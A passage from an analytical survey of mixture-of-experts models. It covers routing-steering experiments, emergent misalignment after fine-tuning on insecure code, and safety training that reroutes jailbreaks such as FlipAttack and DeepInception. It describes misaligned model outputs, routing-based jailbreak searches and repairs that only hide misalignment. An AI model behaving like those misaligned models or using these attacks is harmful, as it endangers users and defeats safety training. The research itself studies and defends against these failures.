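The opposite experiment changes only the routing and leaves the activations alone. Ye and colleagues had argued that a token's path through several layers of experts reflects its meaning, but they had only observed paths. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether forcing a token onto a path changes what the model does.

They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and recorded which expert scored highest for each word at every layer. The expert that scored highest most often at a layer became that layer's target. While the model generated text, they usually added 8 to the target's router score in the middle layers (16 to 31). The router chose the other seven experts as normal.

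Any large change to the routing might disturb the output, so Athmaram and colleagues compared each path with a random path, which gave the same bonus to one randomly drawn expert per layer. If the religion path raises the probability of religious words and the random path doesn't, the choice of experts must matter.

The clearest effect was on format. Athmaram and colleagues steered layers 8 to 39 so that colons introducing a variable's type in Python code followed the path of a colon in a clock time. The share of digits in the text rose from 0.087 to 0.792, while the random path lowered it to 0.018. They report a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the increase over the unsteered model is about ninefold. The printed examples are mostly long strings of digits, such as "188108824081", rather than recognisable times.

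Forcing a concept path had a much smaller effect on the text. The researchers built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Because the source words were Chinese, the path couldn't raise the probability of English words simply by repeating them. The total probability of English religion words was about seven times as high as with the random path, with an increase on 54 of the 60 prompts. A money path raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold, but these words made up about 1% of the generated text, no more than with the random path.

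Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats reinforce themselves and concepts don't. Once the model has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely. Steering only the first four tokens brought the share of digits to 0.60, which is consistent with this. But they didn't run the equivalent test for concepts, and there is a simpler explanation. The religion path raised the probability of religion words from 0.12% to 0.83% per token. Even at the higher rate, a 120-token passage would contain about one such word, so a sevenfold increase could easily go unnoticed in a short text.

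The size of the bonus also matters. Because the router uses a softmax, adding 8 to an expert's score multiplies its weight by about 3,000 before rescaling. The target expert ended up with about 96% of the total weight, compared with 42% for an expert that ranks first without a bonus. When the researchers set the religion expert's weight to 0.42, religion words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model (uncertainty range 1.4 to 9.8), but the increase was no longer statistically significant on a second list of religion words. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the increase disappeared.

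These results show that some paths can push the output in a particular direction, but not that the model depends on those paths in normal use. Athmaram and colleagues found no reliable difference between removing one expert that the model had selected on its own and removing a similar expert outside the path, perhaps because the other seven experts compensated.

By contrast, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) found strong effects from blocking single experts. Blocking one expert for words about time reduced their probability by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one for places reduced the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking random experts had no effect. But blocking two other experts with equally clear labels made almost no difference, and the model was tiny, with about 80 million parameters and experts that each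 amounted to a single neuron. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, so labels that predict the effect of blocking an expert in the small model may not do so in the larger one.

### Why the result changed between sparse models

Athmaram and colleagues repeated the religion experiment on three other sparse models.

| Model | Experts selected / available | Concepts with their own path, out of 6 | Religion-word probability relative to random path |
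|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 6 | 7.1 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 / 60 | 3 | 3.2 times |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 6 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 5 | 0.2 times |

The effect did not appear in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where religion words were less likely than with the random path. A finding can therefore fail to transfer even between small sparse models. Testing only the two Qwen models would have made the effect seem much more general than it is.

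The results only weakly support Athmaram and colleagues' claim that steering works where concepts have their own paths. OLMoE gave all six concepts separate paths and hardly responded, while Qwen1.5-MoE separated only three and responded more. The two models that responded most have the lowest routing ratios, but they also come from the same developer. The four models also differ in size, training data and design, so comparing them can't show which of these factors explains the response.

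They suspect that promoting one routed expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite has little effect because the shared experts, which always run, carry much of the concept. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why standard steering changed facts more often in this model than in the other five. However, the increase over the unsteered model was slightly larger in Phi-mini-MoE, which has no shared expert, and standard steering did not improve DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on TruthfulQA. Shared experts are a plausible cause, but nobody has isolated their effect. Switching them off or retraining the same model without them would be a better test.

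### Tools that leave out the experts

OLMoE's weak response was at least partly due to how the steering method affected its expert weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the weights of the selected experts so that they sum to one, but OLMoE doesn't. The same bonus therefore raised the total weight of OLMoE's experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, so the experts contributed far more to the residual stream than usual. Format steering failed completely in this setting. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total weight at its normal level, the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Because the original procedure had run without an error, a researcher who stopped there would have attributed the failure to the model instead of the method.

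A tool can also report success after missing most of the model. Programs that edit weights often find the matrices they need by name. A sparse model may store its experts under other names or combine all the experts in a layer into one large array. A program written for dense models might then edit the attention matrices, skip the experts and finish without an error.

An editing program that skips the experts would miss nearly all of a sparse model's parameters. In Mixtral, for example, the experts hold 97% of them. If a laboratory used such a program to remove dangerous knowledge about pathogens, the log might list all 32 layers as edited even though at most 3% of the parameters had changed. The omission would matter because the experts are Mixtral's feed-forward networks, and the causal tests that Athmaram and colleagues cite indicate that models recall facts mainly in the feed-forward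 networks of the middle layers.

A behavioural test might not reveal that an edit meant to remove knowledge had left the experts unchanged. Changes to attention alone could make the model fail the laboratory's test questions while the experts still held most of the knowledge, which differently worded questions might then bring out. Comparing every weight array before and after the edit would show directly whether the experts had changed.

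## Fine-tuning experiments on dense and sparse models

Fine-tuning also changes a model's weights, but the training examples determine the changes. In a sparse model, it can change the attention layers, the experts or the router. Researchers have looked for emergent misalignment in many dense and sparse models, which makes it the best test for comparing the two architectures, but their results conflict.

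In the original experiment, from February 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. A copy trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's architecture, so this result isn't clear evidence about dense models.

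### Evidence that sparsity protects

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports fine-tuning Mixtral, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. The sparser models became less misaligned, and the paper suggests sparsity as a way to contain the misalignment.

Three models are very few to support this conclusion, since they would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Ranking them by active parameters (12.9, 3.6 and 3.3 billion) also gives the same order as ranking them by sparsity, so computation per token would explain the result just as well.

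In *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, Yan, Xu and He (2025) also conclude that sparse models are less vulnerable, but their experiment was nearly the reverse of Betley and colleagues', which used harmful training data and innocent questions. Yan, Xu and He trained models on ordinary maths problems and measured a harmful rate, the share of 300 openly malicious requests that a model helps with.

Before any fine-tuning, the sparse model had the lower harmful rate in all three of Yan and colleagues' pairs. For example, Mixtral helped with 35% of the requests, while the dense Mistral-7B helped with 76%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control these comparisons. The sparse models have several times as many total parameters, but the paper's other results allow a fairer comparison for Qwen. Qwen3-32B, a dense model of about the same total size as the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a harmful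 rate of 7.6%, compared with 7.4% for the sparse model. The rates differed clearly only when the models reasoned before answering, at 23.1% for the dense model and 14.1% for the sparse one.

The table shows how much the harmful rate changed, in per cent, after training on each of three sets of maths problems. The dense model comes first in each pair.

| Dense / sparse pair | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
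|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen1.5-MoE | 12.2 / −4.1 | 10.5 / −0.9 | 8.7 / 1.3 |
| Phi3-4B / Phi-3.5-MoE | 1.5 / 0.0 | −0.6 / 1.0 | 5.8 / 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral 8x7B | −2.6 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 4.8 | 11.3 / 14.2 |

On average, the dense models degraded more than the sparse ones. But the sparse model did better in only five of the nine comparisons, and Mixtral did worse than Mistral on every dataset. Most of the average difference comes from the Qwen pair, which compares models from different generations. Without that pair, the sparse models degraded more on two of the three datasets.

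Yan and colleagues suggest that sparse models keep reasoning and safety in separate neurons. They identified the 100 neurons most often active on maths problems and the 100 most often active on malicious requests. The two groups shared no neurons in 83% of the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but shared at least one in every layer of Qwen3-4B. However, each layer has 98,304 expert neurons in the sparse model and 9,728 neurons in the dense one. If the researchers took 100 neurons per layer, two random groups would share no neurons about 90% of the time in the sparse model and 36% in the dense one. Much of the apparent separation could therefore come from the sparse model having ten times as many neurons per layer.

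In January 2026, a hackathon team tested a more unusual design, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and combines experts and attention with Mamba layers, which carry a compressed summary of the earlier text. The team trained it on insecure code, once with a small set of added weights and once by updating every weight, and collected 1,200 answers at each of many checkpoints during training. At no checkpoint were more than 0.6% of the answers misaligned. However, the team used one random seed per condition and judged most of the checkpoints by keyword search and manual inspection, which could miss subtler cases.

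The team's main explanation is that training on code mostly changes the experts that handle code and leaves alone the experts that handle conversation. This is plausible, but the attention layers change too, and Lasy and colleagues found that single experts cover many unrelated subjects. A result from a dense model also counts against this explanation. Chua and colleagues, cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), trained the dense Qwen3-32B on insecure code and found no emergent misalignment. If a sparse model of similar total size resists the same training, its experts may therefore have nothing to do with it.

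### Large sparse models that became misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest of these comparisons, using 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated the training with a second random seed. They then gave the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about threatening the person with a gun. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned.

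The effect is the average score after fine-tuning on secure code minus the average score after fine-tuning on insecure code, which removes any damage caused by fine-tuning on code in general. Schreiber and Goldstein called the effect consistent if it was statistically significant with both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both large and sparse, met this criterion. Neither gpt-oss model showed a significant effect with either seed.

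The study concludes that size matters more than architecture and that there may be a threshold around 200 billion parameters. The case for a threshold is fragile. The dense Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average effect than Qwen3-235B (1.53 points compared with 1.12), but it missed the consistent group because one of its seeds gave a p-value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 cutoff. The largest dense model in the study has 70 billion parameters, so the results can't show how a dense model with 235 or 671 billion would behave.

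A second team also found clear effects in large sparse models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on insecure code and scored their answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions from 0 to 100. The smaller model's score fell from 93.1 to 61.0, and the larger one's from 88.8 to 53.5. Training on secure code also lowered the scores, to 82.1 and 83.5 respectively, so a comparison with only the original models would have overstated the effect of insecure code.

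The gap between secure and insecure code was 21 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger, which activates a smaller share of its parameters (4% compared with 9%). If sparsity were strongly protective, the larger model should have had a smaller gap. But the models also differ in size and age, so the comparison doesn't show that sparsity widens the gap either.

Costa and Vicente think that insecure-code training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. They asked Qwen3-235B to play each of 1,000 characters and recorded its residual-stream activations. These activations varied along fewer directions after insecure-code training than after secure-code training, most clearly in the final layers. The analysis needed no changes for a sparse model because it used no measurements from inside the experts.

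The training data can matter more than the architecture. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became significantly misaligned, including both gpt-oss models and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen. Medical advice is closer to the test sentences, many of which concern harm and safety, so some of the effect may be ordinary learning of the task. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) offers an explanation that applies to both dense and sparse models. In four dense models and gpt-oss-20b, features linked to harmful advice lay closer to features for harmful behaviour than features from harmless data did. Strengthening the harmful-advice features would then also strengthen the harmful-behaviour features.

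### Total or active parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the effect of insecure code. They measured the size of sparse models by total parameters because, they reasoned, all the weights might influence the effect of fine-tuning. This choice matters a lot because DeepSeek-V3.1 has by far the most total parameters of any model in the study but fewer active parameters than Llama-3.1-70B.

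The next table shows each model's effect averaged over the two seeds, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which has only one. It also lists the developers' active-parameter figures for comparison.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 37B | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 37B | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (dense) | 70B | 70B | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | 1.12 |
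| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 3.3B | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 3.3B | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 5.1B | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (dense) | 8B | 8B | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (dense) | 8B | 8B | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (dense) | 4B | 4B | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (dense) | 70B | 70B | −0.02 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | 3.6B | −0.97 |

If $x_i$ is a model's size and $y_i$ its average effect, the correlation is

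$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

This comes to 0.83 with total parameters and 0.42 with active parameters. Both figures are calculated here from the published results, and Schreiber and Goldstein do not report them. Their 0.67 also includes GPT-4o, at an assumed 200 billion parameters, but adding GPT-4o to this calculation gives 0.79. The reason for the difference is unclear.

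With 12 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so total parameters predict the effect but active parameters might not. However, this difference depends mostly on two versions of one DeepSeek model. Without them, the correlations are 0.51 for total parameters and 0.43 for active parameters. With all 12 models on a logarithmic scale, which gives the largest models less influence, the correlations are 0.74 and 0.58.

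The distinction matters for a system like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. A straight line fitted to total parameters predicts an effect of 6.6 points on the ten-point scale, while one fitted to active parameters predicts 1.3. Neither prediction is reliable, since the first extends the line to more than twice the largest size tested. But a laboratory estimating its risk from smaller models would have to choose between total and active parameters, and the evidence for choosing total parameters is only moderately good.

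Neither measure explains the differences between models with the same architecture. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version differ by 1.9 points, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models differ by 1.5. These gaps must come from earlier training or chance, and they are larger than the average effect in Qwen3-235B. A 1.5-point difference between a dense and a sparse model is therefore little evidence about the effect of sparsity unless both had the same earlier training.

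### Other reasons the studies disagree

Chance probably affects these results more than most of the studies allow for. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, three models had a significant effect with one seed but not the other. With one seed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct became significantly more aligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Costa and Vicente's analysis of Qwen3-235B's activations used only one training run per condition. A single run of Qwen3-30B-Base could have given an effect of 0.34 or 1.00, and only 1.00 would have counted as misalignment.

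The studies also measured misalignment differently, with some reporting an average score and others the share of answers below a cut-off. In Schreiber and Goldstein's repeat of the GPT-4o experiment, the model fine-tuned on insecure code scored an average of 11.7 points lower on the eight original questions than the one fine-tuned on secure code, and 7.5% of its answers fell below the cut-off. For Qwen3-235B, they found an effect of about 11 points when converted to a 100-point scale, roughly half of Costa and Vicente's 21.

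Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, with one seed each, and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Models with almost identical overall rates of misalignment often had very different rates of each behaviour. If a dense model becomes more deceptive and a sparse one more abusive, a single score could make them look equally affected.

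Their test also leaves out questions on the training subject, because a model trained on insecure code that writes malware on request has only learned its task too well. Other controls track refusals and loss of ability, because fine-tuning can make a model incoherent, which may look like misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found almost no increase in misalignment in models trained on the same prompts with good answers, which suggests that the effect comes from the content of the answers and not from fine-tuning itself.

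The form of the training data also changes the result. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of datasets but changed the format, for example by presenting bad medical advice as the output of a computer function. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers in dense models by an average of 52.5%. They also found that a model became more misaligned on questions whose activations, before fine-tuning, were closer to those of the training data (average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted scores after fine-tuning from activations recorded beforehand. Two studies that use different test questions can therefore disagree even about the same model.

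Li and colleagues also found that a repair can fail to transfer between two fine-tuned versions of the same dense model. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the direction associated with misalignment after insecure-code training was almost perpendicular to the one after medical training, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it more misaligned. The same failure in a sparse model would therefore not be enough to show that the router was responsible, because changing only the training data can cause it in a dense model.

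The researchers also differed in how hard they trained their models. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before significant misalignment appeared. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the most strongly affected model, the last safe copy came at step 8 of 40, so an experiment that stopped there would have found no significant misalignment. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

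Most of the studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 32, then $B$ and $A$ together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many as $W$. The multiplier $s$ is often a constant $\alpha$ divided by the rank, but Domingues and colleagues divided by the square root of the rank. With $\alpha = 64$, the usual rule gives 2 and theirs gives 11.3. Two papers can therefore list the same rank and $\alpha$ but apply quite different changes to $W$.

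In a sparse model, the researcher must also decide which matrices get a LoRA adapter. Applying LoRA only to attention would leave all of Mixtral's experts unchanged. Even if every expert gets an adapter, each learns only from the tokens it receives. If the model then seems to resist misalignment, the reason could be that its experts were barely trained. This can't be the whole explanation, because Turner, Soligo and colleagues caused emergent misalignment in a dense model with a single rank-1 adapter. Fine-tuning one sparse model several times, training only the attention layers, only the experts, or both, would show how much the choice matters.

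### Safety training that reroutes harmful requests

Developers also use fine-tuning to make models safer. In a sparse model, this training can change which experts process a token, which isn't possible in a dense model. A jailbreak rewords a harmful request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. Suppose the rewording sends tokens to experts that help produce a compliant answer. Safety training could change those experts, or it could change the router so that the tokens go to other experts. Either change would make the jailbreaks in the training data fail, but if only the router changed, a new jailbreak might still send tokens to the original experts.

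*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang et al., 2026) argues that ordinary safety fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, relies heavily on the shortcut of changing which experts the model uses instead of teaching the experts themselves to refuse. To test this in OLMoE, the researchers recorded which experts the original model used to process each jailbreak prompt. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use those experts for the same prompt, but let it generate its reply normally. If the experts themselves had learned to refuse, restoring the old routing should have made little difference.

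They ran the same test on a model trained with RASA, their own method, which aims to repair the experts directly. The table shows the share of harmless replies to three kinds of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, old routing restored | RASA | RASA, old routing restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
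| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, restoring the old routing removed between 51% and 73% of the improvement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had changed to some extent, since the rest of the improvement remained.

RASA starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, once plainly, which the model refuses, and once as a jailbreak that works. For each expert $e$ in layer $l$, it calculates

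$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain request})$$

Experts with a high $\Delta$ run more often when the jailbreak succeeds. RASA freezes the router and trains only those experts to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route jailbreaks more like plain requests. It alternates between these two steps.

The restoration test is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning made safety depend on the routing, but the comparison with RASA is uneven. Ordinary fine-tuning had changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA had, so restoring the old routing disrupted that model much more. Fine-tuned experts might also work poorly on tokens that the new routing had stopped sending them, even if they had learned to refuse. Applying a random routing change of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from disruption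 alone. Ordinary fine-tuning had also reduced the use of the suspect experts by only 15 to 18%, which is modest if the model's safety depends on avoiding them.

Liang and colleagues report further tests meant to show that they had found the responsible experts. When they returned the selected experts in the repaired model to their original weights, harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%. Resetting the same number of random experts left the rate at 92%. This is limited evidence that the selected experts were the responsible ones, because RASA had changed only those experts and the router. Resetting them undid nearly all of the training, while most of the random experts had probably never changed. The result shows that the improvement came mainly from the experts and not the router. Copying the repaired experts into the original model supports this too, since it raised the rate from 10% to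 74%.

RASA also retrained a large share of the early experts. In OLMoE, it retrained 234 to 265 of the 384 experts in the first six layers, or about two thirds, and none in later layers. Early layers respond strongly to wording, and a jailbreak differs from a plain request mainly in its wording, so some of these experts may react to the unusual phrasing without causing the harmful answer.

RASA's practical results are stronger than its account of which experts are responsible. Liang and colleagues built an attack that searched for text that would make the model comply while avoiding the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. But the repair was often specific to the kind of jailbreak used in training. After training against persuasion, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless replies to every persuasion attack but to none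 of the FlipAttack prompts. Training on all three kinds together fixed this but raised refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 24%. Liang and colleagues repeated the main findings on Mixtral but did not test a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

Stable routing doesn't guarantee safety either. In another experiment, researchers froze the routers of several open sparse models and retrained less than 1% of the parameters, all of them in experts. This compromised the models' safety training, although the routing hardly changed.

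### Repairs that hide the problem

A repair can also fail without any rerouting. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers tried to repair DeepSeek-V3.1 after insecure-code training by training it further on up to about 43,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Misalignment on the standard questions fell as the number of examples rose, but it persisted even after the most repair training when the prompt included an instruction about coding. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had behaved the same way, and the DeepSeek result extends the finding to at least one very large sparse model.

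Stopping the training early had less uniform results. Schreiber and Goldstein took copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B from before misalignment appeared and instructed them to be evil. Early-stopped DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained version. Early-stopped Qwen, given this and similar instructions, did so 43 to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52 to 53% and about twice the rate of the version trained on secure code. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek but only hidden it in Qwen, even though both models are large and sparse.

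### What tests on small dense models would have missed

Training on insecure code had no significant effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-4B with either seed, but it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 3.7 points out of 10. A researcher who tested only the first two models might have wrongly concluded that this training was harmless. There is little reason to blame that mistake on testing dense models, because the training also affected the dense Llama-3.1-70B, and results from gpt-oss-20b, which is small and sparse, would have been just as falsely reassuring.

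With medical advice, a researcher using small models would have found the problem but underestimated it, because the effect rose steeply with total parameters (correlation 0.90). Turner and colleagues induced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters by choosing suitable data. Small dense models can therefore show that a kind of training is dangerous, but finding no harm in them is poor evidence that the training is safe.

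Knowing only dense models would have been most misleading for safety repair. Repairs to dense models are often superficial too, but they can't work by sending a request to different experts. A researcher used to dense models would therefore have had no reason to restore OLMoE's old routing after safety training, and would have recorded a nearly perfect defence without learning that at least half of the improvement depended on the new routing.

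## What large open sparse models have made possible

The largest effect of insecure-code training in an open model appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Outsiders could study it only because DeepSeek had published the weights. But downloading a model of that size is much easier than running it, and researchers choose which experiments to attempt largely based on the hardware a model needs.

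### How much memory the models need

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 and the related reasoning model R1 store most weights in one byte, so each needs about 671 GB. A dense model with 8 billion parameters at the usual two bytes needs 16 GB, about a fortieth as much.

| Model | Total parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights |
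|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7B | 2 | 14 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | about 0.5 in the experts, 2 elsewhere | 14 GB |
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 8B | 2 | 16 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 2 | 61 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 2 | 94 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 671B | 1 | 671 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 0.5 | 1,400 GB |

Graphics processors in university clusters often have 80 GB of memory each, enough to hold any one of the first four models. DeepSeek-V3 would almost fill nine of them, one more than a server usually has. Running a model also takes memory for the text being processed, which matters for reasoning models because they write so much. Recording activations or training an autoencoder takes still more.

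### What each family lets outsiders test

Mixtral is the simplest of the large families and needs only two such processors. It allows experiments impossible on any dense model, such as forcing a prompt through the experts that handled it before safety training. It is a dated stand-in for a frontier system because it has no reasoning training and uses a much larger share of its experts for each token than newer models do.

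DeepSeek-V3 and R1 offer a more useful comparison because DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so they have the same size and arrangement of experts. Neither scale nor sparsity can explain a behaviour that appears in R1 but not in V3, so the likely cause is the difference in post-training. It is harder to find out which part of the post-training was responsible, because DeepSeek released the weights but not the training problems or reward models.

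Qwen's strength is its range of dense and sparse models, many with a base version. Work on Qwen3-30B-A3B also shows that some questions can't be settled from the weights alone. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model label all 128 experts in one layer and group the labels by subject. It assigned 28 experts to computing and 20 to mathematics and reasoning, while art appeared in only one label. They suspect that the allocation follows the share of code and mathematics in the training data. They couldn't check this because Qwen has not disclosed its training mixture, so they cited the published proportions for Llama 3, a dense model from a different company.

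The gpt-oss models give outside researchers the closest look available at OpenAI's safety training. OpenAI released only the finished models, without base versions, so researchers can study how gpt-oss refuses a request but can't see its weights from before it was trained to refuse.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives researchers a very large sparse model to study. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Moonshot released the weights on 5 November 2026 and that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. It ranked first among open models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which rates models on how well they handle real users' tasks.

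Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with far more computation spent on post-training. Both models' weights are public, so comparing them might show what a large increase in reinforcement learning does to a model of this size. But Moonshot also replaced some of the full attention layers with sparse ones, so differences between the models can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

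### Autoencoders for R1

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, released the first public sparse autoencoders for a model of R1's size. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two of them. Goodfire trained one on R1's activations from a set of reasoning problems the company compiled, and the other on activations from OpenR1-Math, a large public set of mathematics problems. The release's name, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, indicates layer 37 of R1's 61 layers.

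Some of the features correspond to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one line of argument for another. Others could be used for steering. Goodfire could make R1 divide instead of multiply, when asked for 1,024 times 2, by strengthening a feature for division. Strengthening another feature, labelled "answer quickly", shortened R1's reasoning about the meaning of life.

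Goodfire normally steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only when it began after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire guesses that R1 treats the stock opening as part of the prompt. R1's activations give some support for this. Attention sinks, which are tokens with far stronger activations than the rest, normally occur at the very start of a response, but in R1 Goodfire also saw them towards the end of the stock opening.

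If a laboratory fits a probe to the first token of each response, a reasonable choice for a chat model, the probe would read R1 before the model has really begun to answer. The code would run, but the scores would be poor, and nothing would indicate that the token position was the cause.

Goodfire's second surprise was how R1 responded to excessive steering, which usually makes a model fixate on the concept and then become incoherent. With some features, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire suggests that reasoning training may teach a model to notice when its internal state is confused and to correct course. If so, suppressing something like dishonesty could be harder in a reasoning model than in a chat model, because the reasoning model might work around the change.

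A handful of features is weak evidence for this conclusion, and Goodfire says it had not studied either effect systematically. R1 also differs from the models Goodfire had steered before in more than its reasoning training. Layer 37 is followed by 24 more layers with routers, and a very strong steering vector could cause those routers to send tokens to different experts, which might weaken or reverse the steering effect. The routing experiments on smaller sparse models make this explanation at least as plausible as the idea that the model senses its own confusion.

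Testing small dense models could help narrow this down with little compute. DeepSeek also released some that it had trained on R1's written answers, and they write in much the same style as R1. If one of them also reverts under strong steering, routers can't be necessary for the effect. Researchers already use these models for related work. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), for example, compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the model it was made from to find what reasoning training changed internally. But the small models learned by imitating R1's text, whereas R1 learned largely through reinforcement learning, so the internal changes could be quite different even where the writing looks the same.

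### Scaling up to a trillion parameters

Goodfire later trained an autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a sparse reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* mostly describes the engineering. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful autoencoder on a small model, but Goodfire estimated that it needed billions for Kimi K2 Thinking. It collected activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression. Storing all 61 layers at the same rate would take about 2,000 TB.

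The other problem was speed, because processing 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens per second would take almost a year. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, a program for serving models to many users at once. SGLang merges unrelated texts into one batch and splits long texts into pieces, so the added code had to track which activation belonged to which token. Goodfire also had Kimi process existing texts, many tokens at a time, instead of generating new text one token at a time.

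The result was 14,000 tokens per second on a server with eight graphics processors. Ten such servers finish the job in six hours, or 480 processor-hours, for about $1,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The estimate excludes training the autoencoder and covers only one layer, but it suggests that the main barrier to this kind of work is now engineering skill more than the price of computing.

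Sparsity itself caused little trouble. Kimi's weights were spread over eight processors, but Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after each feed-forward block had added its output, when the processors had combined their results. The recording code therefore didn't have to handle the experts separately. As a result, these activations can't show which expert produced a feature. Zhuo and colleagues' method identifies the expert, but it needs the output of each active expert, which in DeepSeek-V3 means nine vectors per token instead of one.

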